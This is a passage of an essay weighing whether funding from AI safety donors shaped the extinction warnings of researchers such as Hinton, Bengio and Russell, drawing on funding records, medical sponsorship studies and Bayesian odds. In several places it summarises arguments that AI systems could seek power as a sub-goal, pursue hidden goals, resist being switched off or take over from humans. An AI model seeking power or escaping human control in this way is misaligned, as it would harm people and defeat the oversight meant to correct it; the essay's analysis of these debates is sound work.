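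Most of the modern worry about badly chosen goals is already in that article. The main difference is that Wiener's operators are too slow to switch their machines off, whereas the machines themselves don't try to stop them. He suspected the problem would get worse as machines improved. He compared them to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

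I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote explicitly about extinction in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He expected a good enough machine to design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". His famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has nearly the opposite emphasis. It begins by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

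Good changed his mind again in old age. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony, and in it he suspected that the word "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by machines. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's assistant gave him a copy after Good's death. The biography is good evidence of what Good believed, but it wasn't a public warning in 1998 because nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. The 1959 report is a better basis for dating his warning. It also shows that Barrat is too late in tracing the idea of an intelligence explosion to work Good did for IBM in 1960.

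No safety philanthropy existed to pay Turing, Wiener or Good. Their warnings show that an expert in computing can come to fear a loss of control by thinking about what machines might do. They are poor evidence of how likely that loss is, because all three men wrote them before anything like a modern AI system existed. The three also hadn't all worked separately. Turing and Good discussed intelligent machines during the Second World War, and Turing and Wiener both cited Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking over.

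### Hinton's change of view

Hinton matters more to the comparison than the three pioneers do, because he knew the systems people now worry about and spoke out when safety donors were already giving large sums to others.

Until 2023, Hinton's public worries about AI concerned how people would use it. He loathed autonomous weapons and feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread fake news. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He told the New York Times, in an interview covered in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

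He gave Lazarus two reasons for the change. The first was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. The second was that copies of one AI model can share what each has learned almost at once, which people can't do. Bengio later credited this comparison between brains and computers to Hinton. Hinton said he had believed for 49 of his 50 years in the field that brains were better. He now thought digital intelligence might be the better form, in which case it would replace us. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in another interview that month, which Fortune (2023) quoted.

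This is Hinton's own account of his thinking, but there are several reasons to believe it. He gave it in the week his resignation became public, more than six months before Brownell's investigation of who was funding the warnings. He named a system that his colleagues at Google knew. The comparison with the brain was also within his expertise, since he had spent his career building networks modelled on it.

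The rest of Hinton's argument could easily have come from other people. He told Lazarus that AI systems would create sub-goals, and that one of the first would be to get more power, because power makes every other goal easier. He compared this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. Omohundro had published much the same point about machines in 2008. Hinton didn't mention him, but said he talked regularly to Sutskever, who was already worried and worked at a company that a safety donor had helped to fund. Hinton may have worked out the point about power himself or picked it up in one of those conversations.

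His estimates of the danger have not risen steadily since. In May 2023 he resisted giving a number, then said, in what he called a "very sloppy" version of an argument from Pascal, that someone who understands very little about two possible outcomes should put each at 50 percent. He has since put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent once superintelligence exists, according to Fortune. The two figures answer slightly different questions, so they don't prove that he became calmer. But the later figure is lower, which is not what a critic would expect if his alarm had grown along with his ties to safety organisations.

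### Why he left Google

Hinton gave modest reasons for resigning from Google. He told Lazarus that he was 75 and found technical work harder because he could no longer keep all the details in his head. He wanted to praise Google's caution, which would be more convincing from outside the company. He also knew that employees censor themselves even when nobody tells them what to say. He was near the end of his career, so he gave up less by leaving than a 40-year-old would have, though people often treat his resignation as a sacrifice that proves he is sincere.

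His remark about self-censorship is still useful because it shows that he felt his salary discouraged him from speaking out. Brownell reports that some former colleagues were outraged that he had kept quiet when Google's AI ethics researchers lost their jobs. Their complaint was about his silence on other harms, but it fits his account of censoring himself while he worked there.

### Hinton's money

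Most of Hinton's known financial ties are to companies that gain when AI grows.

| Source | Date | What it involved | Likely pull on his warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 or 2013 | Bought his start-up for $44 million | Towards calm |
| Google | 2013 to 2023 | Part-time job | Towards calm |
| Cohere | Before or after leaving Google | Financial backer | Towards calm |
| CuspAI | 2024 | Adviser | Towards calm |
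| Vayu Robotics | After leaving Google | Adviser | Towards calm |
| Nobel Prize | December 2024 | About C$700,000 | None obvious |
| Good Ventures | January 2026 | US$700,000 to his university for his advocacy | Towards alarm |

The $44 million was the price of the company, DNNresearch, and not necessarily what Hinton received. He had built its technology with two graduate students, one of them Sutskever (Fortune, 2024). He then worked part-time at Google for a decade, according to CNN. The coverage of his departure doesn't make clear whether he kept shares in Google. If he did, he still had an interest in its success after he left.

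Hinton's links with start-ups are partly personal. Mashdigi notes that a co-founder of Vayu Robotics was his doctoral student. Former computer science students at his university founded Cohere, and University of Toronto's *Jordan Jacobs on AI's 'profound' implications, responsible development* names Hinton among the company's backers. Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton had agreed to advise CuspAI, which uses deep learning to help design new materials and had just raised $30 million. Companies like these could suffer if his warnings led to strict rules or frightened off investors.

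Hinton's university funding shows no sign of safety donors before 2026 either. From 2004 to 2013 he directed a research programme funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, according to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton*. In December 2025 Google gave the University of Toronto $10 million to recruit someone else to a professorship named after him. Hemmadi (2025), in *Google gives University of Toronto $10M for new AI role*, puts the new professor's total budget at $20 million, so Google is paying half.

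Hinton has also cared who pays for research, and he left the United States at least partly for that reason. Hemmadi writes that he left in the late 1980s because of military funding for AI, while Lazarus attributes the move to funding from the State Department.

The Nobel Prize came with 11 million Swedish kronor, about C$1.4 million, which Hinton split with the physicist John Hopfield. Global News reported that he promised C$350,000, half of his share, to Water First, a charity that works with Indigenous communities, and that he was also expected to give to a charity for neurodiverse young adults. Burnaby Now reports that some of the money will pay for a US$10,000 annual prize for new theories of how the brain works. None of these gifts went to a group that campaigns about AI risk.

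Hinton does work with such groups. He sits on the board of the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian organisation, with the Toronto researchers David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, according to WhatsYourTech's *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (2024). The foundation runs the Hinton Lectures, which he set up with the Global Risk Institute, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. Steinhardt, whose workshop at Mila had been funded by Open Philanthropy, gave the 2024 lectures, and Owain Evans, who won one of FLI's 2015 grants, was to give a later series. It is worth asking who funds the foundation and whether it pays its directors. But the lectures began more than a year after Hinton's warning, so they can't have prompted it.

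The comparison changed on 16 January 2026, when the University of Toronto announced in *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had given US$700,000 to support Hinton's work as a "global ambassador for AI safety". The money goes to the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where he is a strategic adviser, and the announcement doesn't mention a salary for him. It makes clear that the gift pays directly for advocacy, which critics suspect donors of buying, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants to Russell and Bengio were mainly for research and training.

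Hinton therefore fails the third rule from January 2026 onward. His earlier statements still count, because no earlier safety grant to him has come to light. He may have expected this grant for some time, since talks at Coefficient Giving's usual pace would have begun between July and September 2025. Even so, he had given the warning for more than two years before then, with no sign that a donor of this kind was paying him or about to.

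### Norvig, Horvitz and Pearl

Three other senior researchers meet the first two rules, and none of them won a grant from FLI in 2015, which clears them with one of the four funders. They belong in the group only provisionally until someone has searched the other three funders' grants for their names. Hopfield would have to pass the same search.

Peter Norvig made the earliest statement, in a 2009 textbook passage on extinction that he wrote with Russell. Money probably doesn't explain the passage, since Norvig worked for Google, which had good reason to prefer optimism, and Russell had no known safety funding at the time. But because they wrote it together, it can't count as two separate discoveries, and a reader can't tell which of them wanted it included.

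Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft, co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 but signed the extinction statement fourteen years later. Of the three statements, his signature is the weakest evidence of personal conviction, because he was accepting one sentence that somebody else had written, and his company's chief technology officer also signed it.

Judea Pearl's endorsement of *Human Compatible* counts as a warning about loss of control, because the book describes that danger. Pearl may never have received money from a safety donor, but a colleague with such funding persuaded him, much as one persuaded Vera.

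### Could a funded campaign have reached them anyway?

A critic may accept that nobody paid Hinton or Horvitz but object that donors paid for the books, conferences and letters that reached them. Brownell's reporting on the groups behind the letters partly supports this. On this view, a successful campaign persuades people to sign without paying them.

The objection works well against Horvitz's signature and fairly well against Pearl's endorsement. It is much weaker against Hinton, because he gave his warning before the campaign made use of it. He told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, and newspapers reported his fears at the start of May. The invitation that used his name to attract other signatories went out in late May.

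Hinton also disagreed with the campaigners' main demand. A few weeks after FLI's pause letter, he told Lazarus that he saw no chance of a pause, since China wouldn't stop even if the West did. If he had simply absorbed the campaign's message, he would probably have called for a pause too. The campaign's publicity may still have affected when he chose to speak, and he had known of FLI since at least 2015, when he signed its first open letter. His letters and emails from early 2023 would show whom he was talking to before he resigned.

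Exposure to the campaign isn't enough to persuade a senior scientist. Sutton read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark to understand the case, and told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for signatories who had been worried in private, according to Popular Science. If he is right, the campaign mostly revealed concern that already existed. But he organised the statement, and no one can check when the signatories' private worries began.

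Some critics think AI companies have a financial interest in warnings of catastrophe. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Amir Hajian, an executive at a Toronto AI company, argued to Brownell that talk of doom helps the largest firms, because they can afford to follow strict safety rules and smaller rivals can't. If so, Horvitz's job at Microsoft might have encouraged him to sign, and it would be wrong to assume that every industry salary discourages warnings. The argument doesn't fit Hinton well, because he had left Google by the time he signed, and Cohere is one of the smaller rivals that such rules would hurt.

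### Which claims the group supports

The group is most useful as evidence for the origin claim. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote decades before safety philanthropy existed, and Hinton changed his mind while a company with an interest in AI was paying him. Critics are therefore wrong to think that no leading scientist would believe in this danger without a donor's support. Hinton's case also makes Bengio's account more believable, since both men describe being shaken by the same generation of language models, and only Bengio had ever held a safety grant.

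Support for the idea claim is good for Wiener and for Hinton's comparison of brains with computers, doubtful for Hinton's argument about power, and absent for Pearl. Only Hinton's persistence has been tested in recent years. He kept warning from May 2023 until at least the summer of 2025 with no known support from a safety donor, so he would very probably continue if Good Ventures stopped paying, though perhaps at fewer events.

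A group chosen because its members gave warnings can't show how common such warnings are among researchers who took no money. LeCun and Sutton are about as eminent as Hinton, and neither is alarmed. Some experts would have spoken out without funding, but donors might still double or triple the share who do. Measuring that effect would require choosing a sample of senior researchers before looking up their opinions, then comparing the shares of funded and unfunded researchers who had warned of catastrophe.

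## What funding can change after a researcher has spoken

LawZero's donors paid for its launch two years after Bengio signed the extinction statement, so their money can't explain why he signed. It could still have affected what he has said since. A researcher who has privately grown less worried may keep quiet about it if forty salaries depend on donors believing the danger is real, and outsiders would think she was still worried.

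### The renewal rule of 2017

The 2017 grant to Bengio's institute is a documented example of a funder putting pressure on research choices. Open Philanthropy (2017) said in advance that it would probably not renew its support in 2020 if Bengio was spending half or more of the money on research directions it didn't find particularly promising. The share for him and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal was $400,000 a year, so they could spend just under $200,000 a year on such directions without endangering the renewal. The institute's staff knew about this condition because they reviewed the text before publication.

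Open Philanthropy also left Bengio free to choose his projects, and it expected to consider the grant worthwhile even if he carried out his proposal unchanged, including the parts its advisers doubted. But it would judge his choices at the end, and a professor in that position has good reason to find out what the advisers like.

The rule applied to research directions and didn't require Bengio to call the danger large. The terms for renewal came closer to his opinions. Renewal was likely if the advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if he and the funder had reached "a better mutual understanding" of how it was valuable. Either side could have changed its view to reach that understanding, but Bengio needed the funder's money.

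The prospect of renewal pushed him towards alarm only weakly, if at all. In 2018, with the decision on renewal about two years away, he told Ford in a published interview that he wasn't concerned about an existential threat from AI. The known awards to Mila don't include a renewal, but that doesn't mean he was punished for the interview, because the records don't show whether he asked for more funding.

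### Topics and payrolls

Donors can influence a researcher's choice of topic more easily than her beliefs. Brownell reports that Cho suspected money influenced both whether junior academics entered the field and what kind of research they did. Cho was giving an opinion, and although his remark implies that money sways junior academics more than senior researchers, he didn't say so explicitly.

Tenure protects senior professors' own jobs, but not those of the people they employ on grants. Suppose a tenured professor employs 12 people on a donor's grant. If the grant ends, she keeps her salary but has to dismiss all 12. A junior colleague with one student has fewer people to protect, so senior researchers can feel more pressure to keep a donor's funding. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and CHAI has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy since 2016, so neither Bengio nor Russell could drop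 the subject of AI catastrophe without harming people who work for him.

Working on a topic can also change what someone believes about it. After five years in AI safety, a researcher has skills and a reputation that would be worth less if the danger turned out to be small. Bengio (2026) described the same process working in the opposite direction in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published on 8 October. He admitted to years of "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing the deep learning work he loved. The convenient belief then was that any catastrophe was remote. Now that his work is LawZero, it is convenient for him to believe that the danger is real and that his remedy will succeed. He may be right about both, but he has admitted that convenience shaped his beliefs before.

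### Publicity

Funding can help a worried person reach more people without making them more worried. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell that he started reading about AI risk in 2015 and came to think it a bigger issue than climate change. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, gave him two grants totalling US$104,000. The grants helped establish his organisation, but they came years after he read the books that persuaded him. Open Philanthropy similarly paid to publicise *Human Compatible* after Russell had written it.

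Funding for publicity can distort the public's impression of expert opinion. Imagine 100 senior researchers, of whom 30 are worried and 70 are not, and each is quoted in the press once a year. Donors then pay for press officers and travel for ten of the worried researchers, and journalists begin quoting those ten people ten times a year. Worried researchers now supply 120 of the 190 quotations, or 63 percent, although they are still 30 percent of the group. A minister who relied on newspapers would greatly overestimate how many experts are worried, even though every researcher was sincere. AI companies also pay for publicity, so the actual distortion could favor either side.

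### What sponsors do to medical research

The best measurements of how sponsors affect findings come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). They didn't all measure the same thing, so each of the main results uses only some of them.

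| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. If 50 out of 100 other studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 out of 100 industry studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The gap is much smaller than in the 1999 cancer-drug study that the philosopher Alvin Goldman cited, but far more research supports it.

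Cochrane found no difference between the industry studies and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, and the industry studies were more often good at blinding, which means hiding who receives which treatment. It concluded that standard checks for bias can't explain the gap. So the technical quality of a funded AI researcher's papers doesn't rule out a sponsor's influence.

One explanation, from Sismondo, is that companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials that companies sponsor. Roughly 70 to 75 percent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms, not to independent researchers as grants. A company with that much control can choose a convenient dose or a weak rival drug for comparison, and can publish successes more often than failures.

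*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* fits this explanation. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of the 106 that also had other funding. The gap between trials with and without an industry employee among the authors was about as wide. Control by the company could explain both gaps, but companies may also choose to test their most promising products themselves.

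### How much carries over to philanthropies

Philanthropies lack most of that control over the researchers they fund. Open Philanthropy didn't run Bengio's experiments or write his papers. We therefore can't use Cochrane's figure of 1.27 to estimate how much a safety grant changes what a scientist says.

Sismondo also cites more relevant evidence. One systematic review found that payments from drug companies influence what doctors prescribe. Committees whose members have financial conflicts also tend to write treatment guidelines that favour the companies involved. In both cases the professionals make the decision themselves, as Russell does when he tells a minister how dangerous AI is. Trial data also limits how far their judgments can stray, whereas anyone estimating the chance of human extinction has very little data.

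Unlike a drug company, which profits when a trial favours its product, Coefficient Giving makes no money when Russell's warnings worry a minister. But its staff have another kind of interest in how large the risk is judged to be, because people who have spent years giving away money to reduce a risk may find it hard to accept that it is small, and an applicant can guess this.

Medical research can't measure this effect well, partly because it tends to treat nonprofit funders as neutral. An example is *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which compared reviews of how artificial sweeteners affect weight. The sweetener industry had sponsored four, and three of them had favourable results. Governments and private nonprofits had sponsored ten, and only one did. If one of those nonprofits existed to campaign against sweeteners, its influence would be hidden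 in the comparison group. (The samples are also tiny, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.07 to 52.)

Sismondo sees no reason to think that funding from outside the industry skews trials in any consistent direction. That is reasonable in medicine, where governments and charities fund research for many reasons. AI safety philanthropies all want to reduce the same danger, so any influence they have on researchers is more likely to push them in the same direction. The medical evidence makes it plausible that this money affects honest people's judgement, but it gives no usable estimate of how much.

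### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Reluctance to criticise a donor is hard to detect because it shows in what people don't say. It is easier to test for when the donor has a known financial interest that the recipient could criticise.

Several of LawZero's donors have had a financial interest in Anthropic. A New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) describes Moskovitz as one of the company's earliest investors and a former non-voting observer on its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

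Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If it funds AI safety work, a rise in Anthropic's share price could mean more money for the researchers who warn about companies like Anthropic. Tallinn's conflict would be more direct if he still owns the shares he bought.

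In his October letter, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He wrote that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others had often spoken about the risk but hadn't done enough to address it, and that safety research had lost priority. The letter came out six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic depends on its researchers, so a Turing Award winner trying to protect his donors' investments would be very unlikely to ask them to leave.

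But Bengio attacked the donors' financial interests more than their opinions. Moskovitz himself told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies that helped make it. So by autumn 2026, criticising Anthropic carried little risk of offending safety donors. Bengio also used the letter to recruit for LawZero, writing that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had promised LawZero several times its known private gifts, so it needed those donors less than before.

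Bengio's milder criticism in January is better evidence in one respect, because he made it before that promise. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Sharon Goldman (2026) reports his view that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He thought competition encouraged them to see their work as beneficial, and compared this to the motivated thinking that had once kept him from facing the danger of his research.

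Bengio has continued to call for regulation since the two governments made their promise. On 13 October, less than four weeks after their announcement, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* on an open letter that called for such a regulator and for AI breaches to be made public. The regulator would presumably cover Canadian companies. The letter is some evidence that government money hasn't silenced Bengio, though criticism of Canada's or Germany's own policies would be stronger.

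A researcher would need more independence to tell safety donors something they didn't want to hear, for example that AI is unlikely to escape human control. Bengio has not said that, but he has become more hopeful.

### Bengio's optimism

Bengio told Sharon Goldman in January that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He said he had since become much more optimistic, and credited his work at LawZero with convincing him that AI could be built without hidden goals. In April he told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that for about eight months he had been working out mathematical conditions under which an AI would be extremely unlikely to do harm because of goals of its own. He now thought that people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than humanity accidentally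 losing control of AI, partly because he saw a way to prevent that loss of control.

Bengio is optimistic mainly about his own approach, and his confidence has grown along with LawZero. In the October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident", and in the same paragraph he mentioned the governments' money and a plan to secure "billions more".

Yoshua Bengio hasn't become calmer about other companies' AI. Before the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He can consistently believe that current systems are getting more dangerous while a safer alternative is becoming more feasible. This is also the message most likely to attract money, since donors want to fund workable solutions to serious problems. An honest researcher with promising results could therefore make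 the same statements as one who was shading his views to please donors.

LawZero's experiments could help show whether Bengio puts his findings ahead of his funding. It plans to train small models by his method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, or that it would be ready in time to matter. As of April, Bengio hadn't published the mathematics, and he accepted that this was one reason AI companies didn't understand what he was doing. If the experiments go badly and he publishes the results and becomes less hopeful, that will be good evidence that he puts his findings first. If he becomes more confident despite bad results, that would suggest the opposite.

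Bengio's warnings are harder to test in this way, because he told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 percent chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable. By that standard, he could become much more optimistic and still have just as much reason to warn, so critics can't treat continued warnings as proof that he is doing it for the money.

### The pay they could earn elsewhere

Defenders can point out that researchers as eminent as Bengio and Russell could earn far more in industry. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion and that many employees will become millionaires. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the debut price, which puts their combined stake at $140 billion, an average of $20 billion each. Bengio's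 choice to work at a nonprofit in Montreal suggests that getting rich is not his main aim.

That doesn't make his choice a sacrifice for the sake of his warnings. Both men were professors long before such fortunes existed, probably because they like academic work, and neither is known to have turned down a particular offer from an AI company. Bengio also wouldn't have to stay silent to earn that kind of money, because an executive can warn about AI and still become very rich from it. He wrote in October that Altman and Amodei had given speeches "very similar to mine" at the UN Security Council.

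Bengio gives up possible wealth by staying outside the companies, but he gets a laboratory devoted to his own idea, which many scientists would prefer. Giving up that money is therefore good evidence that he isn't motivated by greed, but much weaker evidence that a donor couldn't influence him in other ways, such as through his concern for his staff or his wish to see Scientist AI succeed.

Anthropic's wealth may soon put more researchers under pressure. Besides the founders' pledges, the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the debut valuation. By comparison, Open Philanthropy and its successor have given just over $4 billion to all causes since 2014. It is unclear how much of the new money will go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

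Bengio would need billions of dollars to train a full-scale version of his system, yet he has publicly rebuked Amodei, who could become one of the largest donors in the world. His possible need for Amodei's money makes the October letter stronger evidence of his independence than Moskovitz's old stake does. Other safety researchers will soon have to decide whether to ask for Anthropic's money. What they write about the company now is worth saving, to compare with what they write once it starts giving.

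## How much the order of events proves

Russell warned of extinction before receiving any known safety grant, Bengio took a grant before he warned of it, and Hinton had none when he spoke out. People on both sides cite the order of these events, but they rarely say how likely each order would be if money had caused the concern. Rough estimates of those probabilities won't give a precise answer, but they show which assumption matters most.

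### From two timelines to odds

A researcher may have first warned of catastrophe when she had no known funding from safety philanthropy. Either her concern arose independently of such funding, or funding she had received or hoped for led her to it. The dates are evidence for one explanation only if they are more probable under it than under the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of researchers whose concern arose independently warn before their first known grant, while the other 10 percent take a grant for a technical project and become worried later for unrelated reasons. Suppose also that 30 percent of researchers whose concern came from money warn first, because some speak up in the hope of a grant and some early payments never become public. A warning before the first known grant is then three times as probable if the concern arose independently as if it came from money.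 This ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.3, is called the likelihood ratio.

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, as the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* explains it for forensic scientists, connects the odds before and after a piece of evidence:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now think there is a 75 percent chance that the researcher's concern was independent.

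The answer is different from 90 percent because that figure is the chance of an early warning if the concern was independent, not the chance that the concern was independent given an early warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has an example with real numbers. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57 percent were 75 or older, but only about 8 percent of Americans that old died that year. Being 75 or older was strong evidence of death, since it was about ten times as common among those who died as among those who survived. Yet most people that old lived through the year, because few Americans of any age died.

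The starting odds therefore matter as much as the dates. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky 2016) uses the same 90 and 30 percent for a medical test, but with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 percent, so the patient is still probably healthy. A critic who starts with odds of 1:4 that a researcher is independent would also end at 43 percent.

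All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Odds before | Early warning if independent | Early warning if money drove it | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 to 4 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 4 to 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 1 to 1 | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 to 1 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
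| 1 to 1 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Raising the 90 percent to 100 barely changes the result. The third column matters far more, so an investigator should spend most of their effort estimating how likely a researcher motivated by money would be to leave the same record. In 2009, when Russell and Norvig published their passage on extinction, there were hardly any donors to impress, so a figure near the 5 percent in the last row is reasonable. For a professor who first spoke up while FLI was accepting applications in 2015, 60 percent might be too low.

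Nobody has measured how often researchers motivated by money warn before they are paid, the way doctors can measure how often a test gives a false alarm. According to the University of Dundee guide, Bayes' rule removes subjectivity from how people update their beliefs, but not from the probabilities they put in. Two people who disagree about Russell can at least use the rule to find out whether they differ over the starting odds or over what the dates show.

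Under the same assumptions, a grant that came first would lower even odds of independence to 1 to 7, because it would happen in 10 percent of independent cases and 70 percent of money-driven ones. But Bengio also publicly dismissed the danger after taking the money. Suppose that half of the independent cases with an early grant would include such a dismissal, but only a tenth of the money-driven ones. The two probabilities become 5 and 7 percent, and the odds rise to 5 to 7. His concern also appeared within months of ChatGPT. If that timing is four times as likely when technology caused the change as when money did, the odds rise to 20 to 7, or a 74 percent chance of independence. Readers who doubt the factor of four can substitute their own, but considering only the order of events leaves out most of the evidence.

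### Why a later grant says little

Suppose the researcher who warned early wins a safety grant three years later. Funders look for people who are already concerned, so an independent researcher is likely to get a grant too, although critics often treat the grant as decisive. If 60 percent of independent researchers and 70 percent of money-driven ones eventually receive a grant, the likelihood ratio is 0.86. Odds of 3 to 1 in favor of independence then fall to about 2.6 to 1, and the probability drops from 75 to 72 percent.

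GiveWell's notes of a private talk with Russell suggest how funders find such people. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) ends with a list of four other people to talk to: Horvitz, Selman, Bostrom and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Selman and Bostrom both won FLI grants the following year, in a competition that GiveWell's staff helped to assess. A funder who finds researchers through others already interested in the subject will end up funding many people who were interested before the search began.

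This selection clears individuals of suspicion but creates a problem for the field. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a research community "without corrupting any particular individual". The argument requires that researchers use a variety of methods and that the system rewards merit. A company can then support the scientists whose methods already suit it, and as they succeed, the field shifts toward those methods.

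Something similar could happen with opinions about AI. Suppose ten professors, two of them worried about catastrophe, each train three doctoral students, and donors then pay for nine more students in each of the two worried professors' laboratories. Half of the 48 new researchers now come from those two laboratories, although no professor has changed her mind. Open Philanthropy wanted growth of this kind when it funded Russell's centre. The growth misleads only outsiders who treat the number of worried researchers as a measure of how convincing the evidence is, as ministers and journalists often do.

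A critic can therefore accept the origin claim for every senior researcher and still object to the funding. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes a different objection that is also compatible with the origin claim. It argues that the people who warn of extinction might have reached their view in good faith, but that others with different intentions are exploiting them.

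### Hopes, early contact and late dates

When a researcher's warning came before the grant, the critics' best reply is that researchers can expect money before they receive it. In the 2015 competition, FLI announced the awards on 1 July, but Musk's gift had been public since 15 January. A researcher who first warned in March 2015 would have done so before the award but after the incentive existed. The warning should therefore be compared with the first day the researcher could reasonably have hoped for money, which for some people was well before Musk's gift.

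By early 2014 GiveWell, which co-founded Open Philanthropy, was asking senior computer scientists about AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy lists published conversations with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University on 19 February, with Russell on 28 February, and with Dietterich. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich said that research grants would probably make academics more interested in studying safety. He also said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings of experts, and suggested AAAI as the organiser. So more than eight months before Musk's gift, a leading academic had himself suggested to a funder that money might draw academics into the subject.

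Dietterich told GiveWell that he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improving machines was likely, though he didn't rule it out. He said that CALO, a digital assistant he had worked on, could run for only about a week before its memory disks were full. If the hope of funding reliably led researchers to sound alarmed, we would expect to see alarm in this conversation, but one counterexample can't show how often funding has that effect.

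If a researcher expected money, draft proposals and dated applications would show it. University research offices usually keep applications, including failed ones, which matter as much here as successful ones.

Critics can also object that contact with a funder may influence someone before any grant exists. This objection applies to Russell, who spoke to GiveWell, a potential funder of work on AI risk, seven weeks before his article with Hawking appeared in April 2014. The notes also show that he was already on CSER's advisory board, and that CSER hoped to get more people and agencies to fund such work.

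The notes help his case, however, because they record no offer of a grant to him and no request for one. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years of technical work, after which government funders such as DARPA or the National Science Foundation might pay for a full programme. GiveWell didn't name AI risk as a priority cause until March 2015. He also described "The Big Picture", a workshop he had run in the late 1990s, which gave him the impression that most of his colleagues weren't interested in AI's long-term effects. The notes are GiveWell's overview of his main points, not a transcript, so they may omit something. A critic can reasonably discount the 2014 article, but the 2009 textbook passage came more than four years before this conversation.

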